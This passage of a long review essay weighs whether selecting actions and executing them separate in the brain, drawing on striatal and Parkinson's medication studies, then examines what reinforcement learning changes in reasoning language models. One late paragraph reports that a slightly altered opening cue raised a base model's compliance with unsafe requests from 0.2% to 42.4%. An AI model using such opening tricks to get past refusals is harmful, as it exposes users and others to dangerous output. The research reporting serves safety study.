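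The sequence fits the model well and is hard to reconcile with the standard pattern. It may also explain the late firing that supports the late-selection view, since that firing could help the animal learn. If so, anyone inferring an animal's choice from striatal activity would have to measure the difference between the pathways before the movement, because high activity in both may only reflect what the animal is already doing.

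However, the mice were not learning a task, so the recordings do not show that the copy contributes to learning. The copy's route is also unknown. It would have to reach the right neurons for each action, through synapses that do not themselves change with reward, and neither condition has firm experimental support. A journal reviewer of Lindsey and colleagues' paper also asked what happens when actions follow each other quickly. If a mouse turns, sniffs and rears before a reward arrives, the striatum may hold traces of all three actions. Lindsey and colleagues replied that the copies would not disrupt the next choice, but agreed that working out which action to credit for the reward remains a problem, as it does in other reinforcement learning models.

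### Learning from actions the striatum did not select

The motor cortex and cerebellum can also drive behaviour without the basal ganglia, so an animal sometimes does something its striatum did not select. The striatum still needs to learn from the result, and it can do so only if it registers which action the animal took. Similarly, a learner driver whose instructor grabs the wheel can learn from the swerve only by registering which way the car went.

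Reinforcement learning researchers call this *off-policy learning*, in which a system improves one policy using actions from another. The efference copy makes this possible because it signals the executed action, whatever caused it. Lindsey and colleagues simulated a task with ten situations and ten actions, in which a second pathway pushed behaviour towards the correct answer. When that pathway had much of the control over behaviour, the striatum learned well if the copy matched the executed action, and poorly if it matched the action the striatum would have selected on its own.

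The dopamine signal also has to change. If the tutor pathway nearly always picks the right action, reward soon becomes fully predictable in that situation. An error calculated from the value of the situation, r − V(s), then shrinks to zero, and learning stops even if the striatum can't yet choose correctly on its own. Lindsey and colleagues instead use r − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the striatum's current estimate of the value of the action the animal took. This error persists until the striatum has learned the action too. In dopamine recordings from 14 freely moving mice, this version predicted transitions between syllables significantly better than the alternatives they tried.

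One reviewer disputed the term "off-policy", arguing that it normally describes which future action a learner assumes when it estimates value, and that tasks with immediate rewards cannot distinguish off-policy from on-policy learning. Lindsey and colleagues use the term to mean that the striatum's policy can differ from the behaviour of the whole animal. They accept that a convincing demonstration would require experiments that separate the striatum's influence from that of other regions.

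If this account of the anatomy is right, the basal ganglia may not finally determine what an animal does, which the late-selection view also holds. An edit to the striatum might also not last. If another pathway kept producing the unwanted action and reward kept following, the striatum would learn to favour that action again.

Some changes in selection may not need reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. In the rearmost part of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mice moved but barely changed in response to reward. The rise during movement shrank as the mice learned which movement went with each sound, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar sound. Greenstreet and colleagues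 conclude that this dopamine response signals an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action.

Artificially stimulating this dopamine during a choice made the mice more likely to repeat it. Destroying the neurons that supply the dopamine slowed learning and lowered the mice's final accuracy, but did not change how long they took to move to the reward ports. The dopamine signal strengthens good and bad choices alike, so it cannot by itself lead the mice to a rewarding action. It seems to stabilise choices that reward has already made common, which would help explain how animals come to act out of habit without evaluating the choice again.

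### Parkinson's disease and its medication

Parkinson's disease gradually reduces dopamine in the brain. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors. These drugs are meant to help people move, but they also affect what people learn to choose.

In *By Carrot or by Stick*, Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly (2004) tested 30 patients and 19 healthy people of similar age. In the main task, participants saw pairs of unfamiliar Japanese characters and chose one character from each pair by pressing a key. In the easiest pair, character A was correct 80% of the time and character B 20%. The researchers then paired A and B with other characters to see whether participants had mainly learned to choose A or to avoid B.

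A computer model of the basal ganglia had led the researchers to expect opposite biases in patients on and off medication. Patients off medication have too little dopamine for a strong rise after success, while medication may fill in the dip that should follow an error. As predicted, patients on medication did relatively better at choosing A, and those off medication did relatively better at avoiding B. With only nine patients in each group, the evidence from this task was modest (p = 0.04), but it was much stronger when the researchers added a second task (p = 0.0019). The difference also appeared from one trial to the next. When patients off medication switched to the other character, their previous choice had been wrong 62.0% of the time, compared with 49.4% for patients on medication.

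The groups did not differ in overall accuracy or in how long they took to learn. Any of twelve keys on the correct side of the keyboard counted as an answer, so clumsy movements did not affect the results. This design isolates choice, but it cannot show that medication did not affect execution, and doctors prescribe these drugs because they improve movement.

Later evidence is mixed. According to *A network model of basal ganglia for understanding the roles of dopamine*, Bódi and colleagues used a different task and found a similar pattern. Patients who had never taken medication were more sensitive to punishment, and recently medicated patients learned better from reward. A meta-analysis, *Disrupted reward processing in Parkinson's disease and its relationship with dopamine state*, pooled 37 studies and found that medicated patients learned more slowly than healthy people. Only four studies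 compared the same patients on and off medication, and together they showed no significant difference. That result is consistent with Frank and colleagues, who also found no overall difference. A drug that improves learning from reward and impairs learning from punishment could leave the average unchanged.

Dopamine agonists can have severe effects outside the laboratory. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reported figures from an international study of 3,090 patients by Weintraub and colleagues.

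| Current disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of these | 17% | 7% |

*Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder in the Luxembourg Parkinson Cohort* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) reported similar rates among 470 patients, 15.4% with agonists and 6.9% without. The risk over several years is higher. A French study followed 411 recently diagnosed patients for about three years on average. Among those who had no impulse control disorder at the start, the estimated five-year risk was 52% for patients who had ever taken an agonist and 12% for those who never had, according to the American Academy of Neurology's press release *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems*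 (2018).

Two findings suggest that the drugs are at least partly responsible for the disorders. The risk rose with the dose and the length of treatment, and of 30 patients with a disorder who stopped taking agonists, half were free of it after a year. However, these patients were not randomly assigned to their drugs, and younger people are both more likely to receive agonists and more prone to the disorders.

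Frank and colleagues' account offers a possible explanation. If betting is the chosen action and walking away is the unchosen one, the activities in the table above imply that a win with δ = +1 shifts the preference towards betting by 0.2, and a loss with δ = −1 shifts it back by 0.2. If a drug stops the signal from falling below −0.2, a loss shifts the preference back by only 0.04. The gambler would then come to prefer betting even while winning and losing equally often. This is only an illustration, and agonists may also promote actions directly, without learning.

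The drugs changed how often these patients shopped, ate and gambled, but presumably not whether they knew how, although the studies did not measure skills directly. This is the clearest human example of a change in selection that alters behaviour broadly while skills remain. Drugs that doctors prescribed for stiffness and tremor also altered spending, diet and sexual behaviour. These changes can be hard to spot. Laura Boylan, a neurologist who wrote an editorial on the French study, pointed out that patients may be ashamed to mention them, may not connect them with their illness, or may not regard them as a problem.

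## Whether selection and execution separate in the brain

The studies of Parkinson's drugs leave open whether the circuits that choose an action also help to carry it out. Researchers can test this more directly by damaging or silencing part of the basal ganglia. If that part only selects actions, an animal that loses it should still perform each action normally, though perhaps at the wrong times. If it also helps carry them out, the movements themselves should change.

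### Learned actions without basal ganglia output

Surgeons perform a version of this test when they treat people with Parkinson's disease by destroying part of an output nucleus of the basal ganglia or implanting an electrode that disrupts its signals. Patients generally move better afterwards and keep the skills and habits they had already learned. The disinhibition model might lead one to expect uncontrolled movement instead, since the output is supposed to hold unwanted actions back.

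However, these patients' basal ganglia were already diseased. In Harvard Gazette's *Possible clue into movement disorders like Parkinson’s, others* (2025), the neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky suggests that in Parkinson's disease the basal ganglia send strong but meaningless signals, which disturb behaviours they would not normally control. If he is right, cutting off those signals would help regardless of what healthy basal ganglia do.

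Experiments on healthy monkeys avoid this problem. Many of them use practised sequences, which people and animals can run as a unit. Turner, McCairn and colleagues point out in *Sequential Motor Behavior and the Basal Ganglia* that we would otherwise have to choose every movement consciously each time we tied our shoes. When researchers use a drug to silence the output region for the arm, monkeys still make well-practised reaches in the right order, but the reaches become slower and shorter. If the basal ganglia only selected actions, we would expect the drug to disrupt the order of the reaches rather than their speed and size, which belong to execution.

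Some modellers propose that learned actions survive because the cortex takes over producing them. In their models, the basal ganglia first learn from reward to favour one action. Each repetition also strengthens direct connections between cortical areas that are active together, whether or not it is rewarded. Eventually these connections can produce the choice alone. If the modeller then cuts the basal ganglia output, the model keeps making the learned choice. It does so even after the reward moves to the other option, because the basal ganglia can no longer change the choice.

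The handover separates learning an action from performing it, but it does not separate selection from execution, because both the choice and the movement survive the loss of the basal ganglia. This supports the claim that other circuits can carry out learned actions, and also suggests that the basal ganglia may no longer select an action once it is familiar.

### A skill that reward built

Ölveczky's laboratory trains rats in a task that they cannot master with movements they already know (Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky, 2022, *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*). A rat gets water for pressing a lever twice, about 700 milliseconds apart. After a failed attempt, it must leave the lever alone for 1.2 seconds. Software tightens or relaxes the range of accepted intervals so that 30–40% of attempts earn a reward. Over about a month, each rat develops a distinctive routine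 for filling the time between presses, which it repeats almost identically from trial to trial.

Dhawale and colleagues used this task in *The basal ganglia control the detailed kinematics of learned motor skills* (2021). Kinematics are the details of a movement, such as its path, speed and timing. The researchers trained rats and recorded from their sensorimotor striatum, the part of the striatum most closely tied to movement. Fadelli (2021), in *Study unveils the role of the basal ganglia*, reports that neural firing there predicted the kinematics of individual trials, while firing in a neighbouring part of the striatum did not. When the researchers destroyed the sensorimotor striatum, the rats went back to the simple presses they had used early in training.

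Wolff and colleagues then disabled different regions and connections in the same task, some in untrained rats and some in experts. The table combines their results with those from the laboratory's earlier lesion studies.

| What the researchers disabled | Effect on untrained rats | Effect on expert rats |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor striatum | Never mastered the task | Lost the learned movement |
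| Neighbouring (dorsomedial) striatum | Started slowly, then caught up | Kept the skill |
| Motor cortex | Never mastered the task | Kept the skill |
| Motor cortex neurons that project to the sensorimotor striatum | Never mastered the task | Kept the skill |
| Thalamic neurons that project to the sensorimotor striatum | No test | Lost the learned movement and could not relearn it |

Control rats needed 18,620 trials on average to master the interval. Rats without a sensorimotor striatum had not mastered it after 30,000 trials, and those that continued past 60,000 still failed.

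The most telling result came when Wolff and colleagues silenced the thalamic neurons. The rats still went to the lever and pressed it, so they had apparently kept the association between pressing and water. But they lost their individual routines and all pressed in much the same way, with what the researchers call species-typical movements. They were still selecting the right action, but they had lost the program they had learned through reward for performing it.

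Part of that program seems to be stored in the striatum. Wolff and colleagues injected the sensorimotor striatum of expert rats with ZIP, a drug that weakens synapses strengthened by learning. Performance fell to the level of early training, and the rats needed about 24,700 trials to recover, at least as many as most rats need to learn the task from scratch. Injections into the motor cortex had no such effect. Scientists are still working out how ZIP acts, so this is weaker evidence than the lesion results.

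The evidence has two other gaps. The virus that silenced motor cortex neurons reached only about half of its targets. The rest seem unlikely to have supported the learned skill, because the same partial silencing prevented untrained rats from learning, and expert rats keep the skill even without a motor cortex. The thalamic neurons also send branches to the cortex, so silencing them could have disrupted activity there. But destroying the sensorimotor striatum had almost the same effect, so the effect probably came from silencing their connection to the striatum.

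The results from these rats are a problem for the handover models, in which practice moves control from the basal ganglia to the cortex. The rats needed the cortex only at first, but they needed the striatum throughout. The models and the rat experiments may involve different kinds of learning, since the task in the models is to choose between two ready-made options, whereas the rats had to construct a movement. Even so, we cannot assume that practice always makes a skill independent of the basal ganglia.

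### Innate behaviour after the same damage

Rats walk, groom themselves and rear up on their hind legs without training. In *Differential kinematic coding in sensorimotor striatum across species-typical and learned behaviors* (2023), Hardcastle, Marshall and colleagues asked whether these behaviours also depend on the sensorimotor striatum. The final version appeared in 2025 as *Differential kinematic coding in sensorimotor striatum across behavioral domains*.

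The researchers filmed seven rats before and after destroying the sensorimotor striatum on both sides of the brain, and seven others before and after sham surgery. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no difference between the groups in how limb, head or trunk speed changed in any behaviour. The lesions did not change the frequency (p = 0.32) or size (p = 0.32) of grooming strokes, or how often the rats walked, groomed or reared. The only reliable difference was in how often the rats sat idle, which changed less in the lesioned rats than in the controls.

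In the six rats that the researchers could compare on the lever task, however, far fewer movements matched the learned routine after the surgery (p = 0.03). A two-sided test on six animals gives a p-value that low only if all six changed in the same direction. Some of the rats had performed the movement around 30,000 times. "Then you lesion the DLS, and they never do that movement ..." Hardcastle told the Harvard Gazette. DLS stands for dorsolateral striatum, another name for the region.

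This contrast deserves more weight than any other finding here because the same lesion spared one set of programs and destroyed another. It supports the view of Redgrave and colleagues that the basal ganglia do not contain the innate programs. It also suggests that reward can build new programs partly inside the basal ganglia, the structure that is supposed to choose among them. Studying only grooming would suggest that execution happens elsewhere, the opposite of what the lever task alone would suggest.

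The results are also a problem for the selection account. If the sensorimotor striatum selected among innate behaviours, rats without it should groom or walk at unusual times or in unusual amounts, and they did not. Defenders of the account can reasonably reply that other parts of the striatum, including those concerned with goals, were intact and could have done the selecting. They can also reply that a rat exploring an enclosure alone rarely has to choose between food and safety, so a damaged selector might go unnoticed. A test that made rats choose between urgent actions would be more informative. With only seven rats in each group, the study could also have missed small effects.

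Recordings showed that neurons in the sensorimotor striatum tracked the details of movement during grooming and walking as well as during the lever task, but with quite different patterns of activity. Ölveczky believes that downstream movement centres respond only to the pattern from the learned task. The researchers describe the basal ganglia as switching "between being an essential actor and a mere observer". A circuit's activity can therefore closely predict a movement that the circuit has no part in producing.

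Other experiments make the line between innate and learned behaviour less sharp. In *Differential controls of forelimb versus whole-body movements by striatum*, a study in rats, silencing the same region with brief flashes of light delayed reaches and interrupted those already under way. It also slowed the rats' walking and made their routes less direct, especially at turns. In *The Role of Striatum in Controlling Waiting during Reactive and Self-Timed Behaviors*, lesions at first made simple reaches to a lever about 11% less consistent.

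The choice of method may explain some of the disagreement. Rats with lesions have days to recover before testing, which gives other circuits time to compensate. Sudden silencing leaves no time for compensation, but it can also disrupt downstream circuits that would recover given time. The lesions therefore show that a rat can walk normally without the region, but not that the region does nothing while a healthy rat walks.

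### When the next step comes from outside

Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating the contributions of sensorimotor striatum*, separated the order of movements from their form. They trained rats to perform the same sequence both by following a visual cue at each step and by practising a fixed sequence until it became automatic.

Destroying the sensorimotor striatum disrupted the order of the automatic sequence, but rats could still follow the cues in the right order. The lesion also changed the kinematics of their movements to a similar degree in both conditions. The striatum was therefore involved in how the rats moved in both cases, but it was needed to select the next step only when they relied on practice, because other circuits could select it from the cues.

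One region therefore contributed to both selection and execution, and its role in selection depended on where the information came from. A simple count of correct sequences would have missed the damage to the movements in the cued condition. In the automatic condition, it would have shown a failure but not that the form of each movement had changed too.

### Changing a movement without changing the choice

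Lesions remove a structure altogether, whereas optogenetics, which uses light to turn genetically modified neurons on or off, lets researchers intervene at a particular moment in a movement. Eric Yttri and Joshua Dudman used it in *Opponent and bidirectional control of movement velocity in the basal ganglia* (2016) to test whether the striatum could learn to change the speed of an action.

Neuroscience News' *Learning How The Brain Controls Movement* describes an experiment in which mice pushed a small joystick to get a sweet drink. Each push took about half a second, and the equipment predicted from the start of the push whether it would be fast or slow. It then stimulated neurons of either the direct or the indirect pathway during only the fast pushes or only the slow ones. The researchers measured how later pushes changed.

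| Pathway stimulated | During fast pushes | During slow pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Later pushes became faster | Later pushes became slower |
| Indirect | Later pushes became slower | Later pushes became faster |

Stimulating the direct pathway seems to have reinforced whatever speed the mouse was using at the time, while stimulating the indirect pathway discouraged that speed. This suggests that the direct pathway is not a simple accelerator, which would always have made the mice faster when stimulated. The changes in speed built up over many trials and lasted after the stimulation stopped, and drugs that block dopamine receptors abolished them. Yttri and Dudman found no effect on action selection or motivation.

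The experiment counts against premise 2 as well as premise 1. The learning resembled the kind that changes an animal's choices, but it changed how the mouse performed an action it had already chosen. In the policy formula, the stimulation changed the execution term, π(a | s, o), but not the selection term. A defender of the selection account could treat "push fast" and "push slowly" as two programs and say that the stimulation changed the choice between them, but because speed is continuous, this would require a separate program for every speed a mouse can learn.

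People show signs of something similar. *Differential modulation of movement speed with state-dependent deep brain stimulation* (2025) reports that the immediate effect of stimulation in patients with Parkinson's disease depended on how fast they were moving at the time. The patients were not learning new speeds, so the parallel with the mice is partial.

### Brief changes in basal ganglia output

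The striatum can influence movement only through the output nuclei. The disinhibition model's clearest prediction is that a pause in their output should release an action. The preprint *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time* (Ruan and Yin, 2026) tested this in thirsty mice that reached through a slit for a drop of water. Two cameras filmed the paw at 500 frames a second, and software divided the sequence into six stages: lift, reach, open, grasp, retract and drink.

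When the researchers silenced the output nucleus for four seconds, the mice reached less often and more slowly. Even a 12.5-millisecond pulse of light was enough to abort a reach. The pulse had the greatest effect while the paw was moving toward the water, and much less once the mouse had begun to grasp. A pulse of the same length that excited the neurons made the paw move faster and bent its path outwards, but did not change the order of the movement's stages.

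Both results are the reverse of what a simple gate would produce. They also contradict an earlier report that exciting these neurons impairs reaching, so other laboratories will need to establish the direction of the effect. *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* (Humphries, 2025) puts the typical firing rate of rodent output neurons at about 30 spikes a second, so a neuron would fire only 0.375 spikes on average during the 12.5-millisecond light pulse. Either the movement is extremely sensitive to a missing spike or the silencing lasted longer than the light.

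Ruan and Yin also found that the average activity of the output nucleus rose during a reach, which they regard as a paradox for the disinhibition model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a selector that works by disinhibition can produce such a rise. In the simplified example of the 2001 model, total inhibition across the three actions rises from 0.6 at rest to 1.0 once action 1 has been released, because inhibition of the losing actions rises by more than inhibition of the winner falls. When Ruan and Yin recorded single neurons, they did find some that became less active during the movement, especially at the start.

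The stimulation results are harder to explain away. Exciting the whole nucleus sped up the reach. If silencing the nucleus aborts a reach by releasing every competing action at once, exciting it should have blocked the reach. Ruan and Yin suggest that the output nuclei help to sustain a motor command while it builds up, so a pause in their activity makes the command decay. They call this explanation speculative.

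Their pulses also had little effect on the next trial, whereas the effects of Yttri and Dudman's pulses accumulated. The animal seems to learn something from stimulation of the striatum, while stimulation of the basal ganglia's output mainly alters the movement in progress. In both experiments, however, stimulating the basal ganglia changed how the mouse executed an action without changing which action it performed.

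### Selection or specification

Humphries divides most current theories of basal ganglia output into two camps. The selection camp holds that pauses in the output determine which action goes ahead, while the specification camp holds that changes in the output set features of the movement, such as its speed or path.

The camps have been hard to tell apart because many experiments compare very different actions, and both camps predict that activity will differ between, for example, walking and licking. *Conjoint specification of action by neocortex and striatum* argues that only similar actions can distinguish the two views. A circuit that selects actions must treat two nearly identical reaches as separate options, so its activity should differ clearly between them, whereas activity in a circuit that specifies movements should differ only slightly. Janelia, the researchers' institute, gives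 the example of picking up a book and picking up a cup.

The Dudman Lab trained mice to reach for a joystick in one of two slightly different positions and pull it, while recording from the cortex and the striatum. The lab reports that only one of its models fitted the recordings, the one in which the two regions specify the movement together. In *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, Rodrigues-Vaz, Athalye and colleagues (2026) had mice either push or pull with the same forelimb muscles, and they identified and stimulated the groups of striatal neurons linked to each action. They conclude that the striatum controls actions even at this fine scale.

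The lesions and the stimulation are better evidence that neurons specify a movement than any correlation between their activity and the movement, because neurons can track a movement without being needed for it. Hardcastle and colleagues recorded neurons that tracked grooming in detail, although the rats could groom without them. The same could be true of some neurons that appear to specify a reach.

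Defenders of the selection view can best reply that the striatum may select small movements rather than whole routines. Redgrave and colleagues always allowed for a hierarchy in which the lowest level selects individual movements. A rat's lever routine could then be a chain of small movements, with the striatum selecting each one as the previous one ends. Losing the striatum would break the chain and leave only the simple press. This fits the finding by Mizes and colleagues that rats lost the order of their automatic sequences. It fits less well with their cued condition, in which the rats still made the right movements in the right order but with altered kinematics.

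The selection camp can also cite experiments that trigger whole behaviours. According to *Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output*, activating particular groups of neurons in the basal ganglia has made rodents turn in one direction, lick, groom or reach. It is hard to explain how a single crude signal could trigger grooming unless some other circuit already contains the details of the movement. The specification camp has to treat these behaviours as extreme settings of a continuous control, which seems reasonable for turning but strained for grooming.

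Humphries proposes a way for both camps to be partly right. He estimates that each neuron in the mouse's main output nucleus has between 13 and 154 target neurons, so the output cannot spell out every detail of a movement. He suggests that each output neuron instead imposes a fixed pattern of inhibition on many targets, and that its firing rate sets how strongly the pattern applies. Adding the patterns together gives

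**f** = **Da**

where **a** lists the activity of the output neurons, **D** contains the strengths of their connections, and **f** is the resulting inhibition on every target. For example, imagine a 20 × 20 map of places to look, with one output neuron for each row and one for each column. Those 40 neurons can release any of 400 places by pausing one row and one column, whereas a neuron for each place would require 400. If a second target lies in the same column, neurons for its row can fire more to suppress it. Increases in output are then as useful as decreases.

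The same change in **f** can select an action or alter its form, depending on what the target is doing. Suppose the command for a leftward reach has a strength of 1.0, and inhibition on it rises by 0.2. If there is no competing command, the reach still happens, but at a strength of 0.8 and more slowly. If there is a competing command for a rightward reach with a strength of 0.9, the rightward reach now wins. A recording of the output would look the same in both cases. Humphries does not claim to know which role matters more, and his theory does not yet explain how the right output pattern is learned.

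His proposal suggests that selection and execution are distinct in behaviour but need not be handled by separate parts of the brain. Whether a researcher can change one without the other depends on the program. Most of the execution of walking and grooming seems to happen outside the sensorimotor striatum, but the striatum holds part of the program for the lever routine.

Even when selection and execution separate in the brain, they often do so in a way that doesn't support the argument about oversight. An overseer wants to change what an agent chooses while leaving its skill intact. In Wolff and colleagues' study, rats kept the choice but lost the skill, and in Yttri and Dudman's, mice kept the choice but moved at a different speed. The best evidence for the separation an overseer wants still comes from patients whose medication changed what they chose and from rats whose bites stayed coordinated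 when drugs switched off the inhibition, although the biting was innate.

A more modest version of premise 1 is still plausible. The dorsomedial striatum helped rats early in learning but was not needed once they had learned the movement, while the sensorimotor striatum was needed throughout. Perhaps some parts of the basal ganglia mainly choose goals or courses of action, while others help to learn and perform the skills needed to pursue them. If so, selection and execution are partly separable, but both can depend on neighbouring parts of the same structure, and reward can train both.

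## What reinforcement learning changes in a language model

Premise 2, the claim that reinforcement mainly changes selection, is easier to test in language models than in animals. Researchers can keep a copy of the network from before reinforcement learning, give it and the trained network the same problem, and have the two write an answer together.

Most of this research concerns *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers make them in two main ways. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the base model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *distillation*, the base model learns to imitate solutions that a stronger model has written. Either way, the resulting model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time.

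### Steering a base model through a solution

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid of a base model and a trained model. The base model supplies the programs, π(a | s, o) in the policy formula, and the trained model determines when to use each one, μ(o | s). If reinforcement learning had changed only selection, the hybrid should do as well as the trained model.

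To find the programs, the researchers collected about 430,000 sentences that reasoning models had written while answering exam questions, and averaged the activations within each sentence. On these averages they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each pattern of activations as a combination of a few recurring directions. They allowed the final versions only 5 to 15 directions, which forced the network to sort the sentences into broad categories. Another language model read examples from each category and gave it a name, such as "Applying Known Formulas".

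The categories seem to be real features of the models. When the researchers retrained one autoencoder from five random starting points, 93% of its categories matched across runs. A person who labelled its 15 categories without seeing their names agreed fully or partly with 14 of those names.

Next, they made a steering vector for each category. They ran the trained model's solutions through the base model and marked every position where the two models predicted different next tokens. At each one, they adjusted the vector for the current category so that adding it made the base model more likely to produce the trained model's token. A second small network learned how strongly to apply the vector. Other researchers use steering vectors to make models safer, but this study used them for measurement.

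The finished hybrid writes each token as follows.

1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
2. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the trained model's activations and picks the most active category.
3. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the base model and the trained model the hybrid closed. On one set of competition problems, the largest base model scored 65.7%, its reinforcement-trained counterpart 95.9% and the hybrid 80.6%, so the hybrid closed about half of the gap. The table gives this share for six of the nine pairs of models, with sizes in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

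| Size | Training | School word problems | Competition problems | Second set of competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Reinforcement | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| 1.5 | Reinforcement | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| 7 | Reinforcement | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| 32 | Reinforcement | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| 32 | Distillation | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| 32 | Imitation, then reinforcement | 29% | 14% | 16% |

The average recovery was about 76% for the four reinforcement-trained models, and the hybrids achieved this by steering only 5–12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 11% for distilled models, but that figure seems to include the model trained by imitation and then reinforcement, since the four purely distilled models average about 8%.

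The 76% average makes premise 2 look stronger than it is. On competition problems, the two smallest models recovered nearly everything, while the 7-billion-parameter model recovered about half and the 32-billion-parameter model 50% to 60%. Reinforcement learning may have improved the larger models' programs as well as their timing, or a dozen or so vectors may be too crude to describe what a larger model does on a hard problem. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

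Four control experiments on the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter models show that the hybrid depends on applying the right vector at the right time. The full method recovered about 77% of the gain on the first two sets of problems. Choosing a category at random cut this to 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions of the same length made the base model worse than it was without steering, and randomising both the category and the direction also produced no gain. Steering at random positions eliminated the gain in the small model but preserved 28% of it in the large one, so timing may matter less in the large model.

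The researchers fitted the vectors to the trained model's own words, which is a weakness because the vectors could have picked up something the model had learned. A dozen vectors cannot store the answers to a thousand problems, but they might carry general habits such as checking a result before moving on. Recovery may be low for distilled models because distillation changed the programs themselves, or because the method is bad at finding vectors for them.

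### Borrowing the trained model's words

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler hybrid with no vectors or categories. At each step, the hybrid compares the base and trained models' most likely next tokens given the text so far. If they differ, it writes the trained model's token. Otherwise, it samples from the base model. The main experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

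| What wrote the answer | Correct on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Hybrid, with the trained model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77–109%). The first of these tokens was always "Alright", the word the trained model usually starts with. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", with no other changes, recovered 35% of the gain.

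The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so four per cent still meant about 250 borrowed tokens in a typical answer. Each borrowed token also changed the text that the base model continued from. The hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's and almost as long as the trained model's.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the borrowed tokens in 38 successful answers and found that about three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Words such as "Wait", which can prompt the base model to check its work, made up less than 3%. In one solution, the hybrid wrote "Wait" after adding up a total, and the base model then checked whether it had counted anything twice. But simple rules that inserted "Wait" at plausible places made the base model worse, cutting its accuracy from 10% to 4.5%, so the benefit depends on context that these rules did not capture.

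This hybrid recovers more of the gain than the one built by Venhoff and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence that the base model already had the programs. This is because a borrowed token can be any word or number, including the one that contains the crucial idea, whereas a steering vector can only push the base model towards one of a few general behaviours. Only 2% of the borrowed tokens were numbers, but a solution may depend on a single number.

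The hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be chance. Switching at random between the two models for whole answers solved about 61.5%, no better than the trained model. Training seems to have made the model's answers more accurate and more alike, and the hybrid got most of the accuracy gain while keeping much of the base model's variety. An overseer might therefore be able to keep a useful change in selection without accepting all of training's other effects.

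### Openings learned from training data

The effect of "Alright" raises the question of how one word can make a model better at mathematics. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, traced such effects to the text that models learned from. They separated the opening of an answer, c, from its continuation, y:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

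where x is the problem. This is the policy formula with a single selection at the start. By supplying the opening themselves, the researchers could measure the continuation on its own.

They searched for openings that the base model was already fairly likely to write, then kept the one that led to the most agreement among its repeated answers to the same problem. This required no answer key. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the best opening was a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". Starting the response this way raised accuracy on competition problems from 42% to 78%, while the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" followed by a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

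Reinforcement learning makes these openings more common. In the researchers' own training runs, the probability of the cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions when given the same text. The base Olmo model matched the trained model's accuracy when it continued from an opening the trained model wrote. In this case, the effect of reinforcement learning was almost exactly the one described in premise 2.

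Wang and colleagues then showed that the word itself is arbitrary. "Okay" began 83% of the artificial worked solutions in a late stage of Olmo's training data. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. Starting an answer with "Chicken" now gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% after the same training on unedited data. The retrained model still used "chicken" for the bird in other contexts. When the researchers also edited the data so that "Okay" introduced questions, starting an answer with "Okay" made the model write a new question instead of solving the one it had, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

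The cue's effect also depends on where it appears. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised Olmo's accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it in any of the next four paragraphs lowered accuracy to 23–30%. An early cue seems to commit the model to a way of working, much as a call-and-return agent runs a program until it ends.

The same openings affected whether the base model complied with unsafe requests. With the blank line before "Okay", it gave harmful answers to 0.2% of them. A version of "Okay" with different spacing and punctuation raised this to 42.4%. Small differences in the opening can therefore select very different behaviour, which is useful for anyone who controls the opening but a risk if users can control it.

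The researchers found no such cue that worked for Llama-3.1-8B. They studied only reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. An opening explained 35% of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, but nearly all of the gain on several mathematics tests in the models that Wang and colleagues studied.

### The trained model still makes the choices

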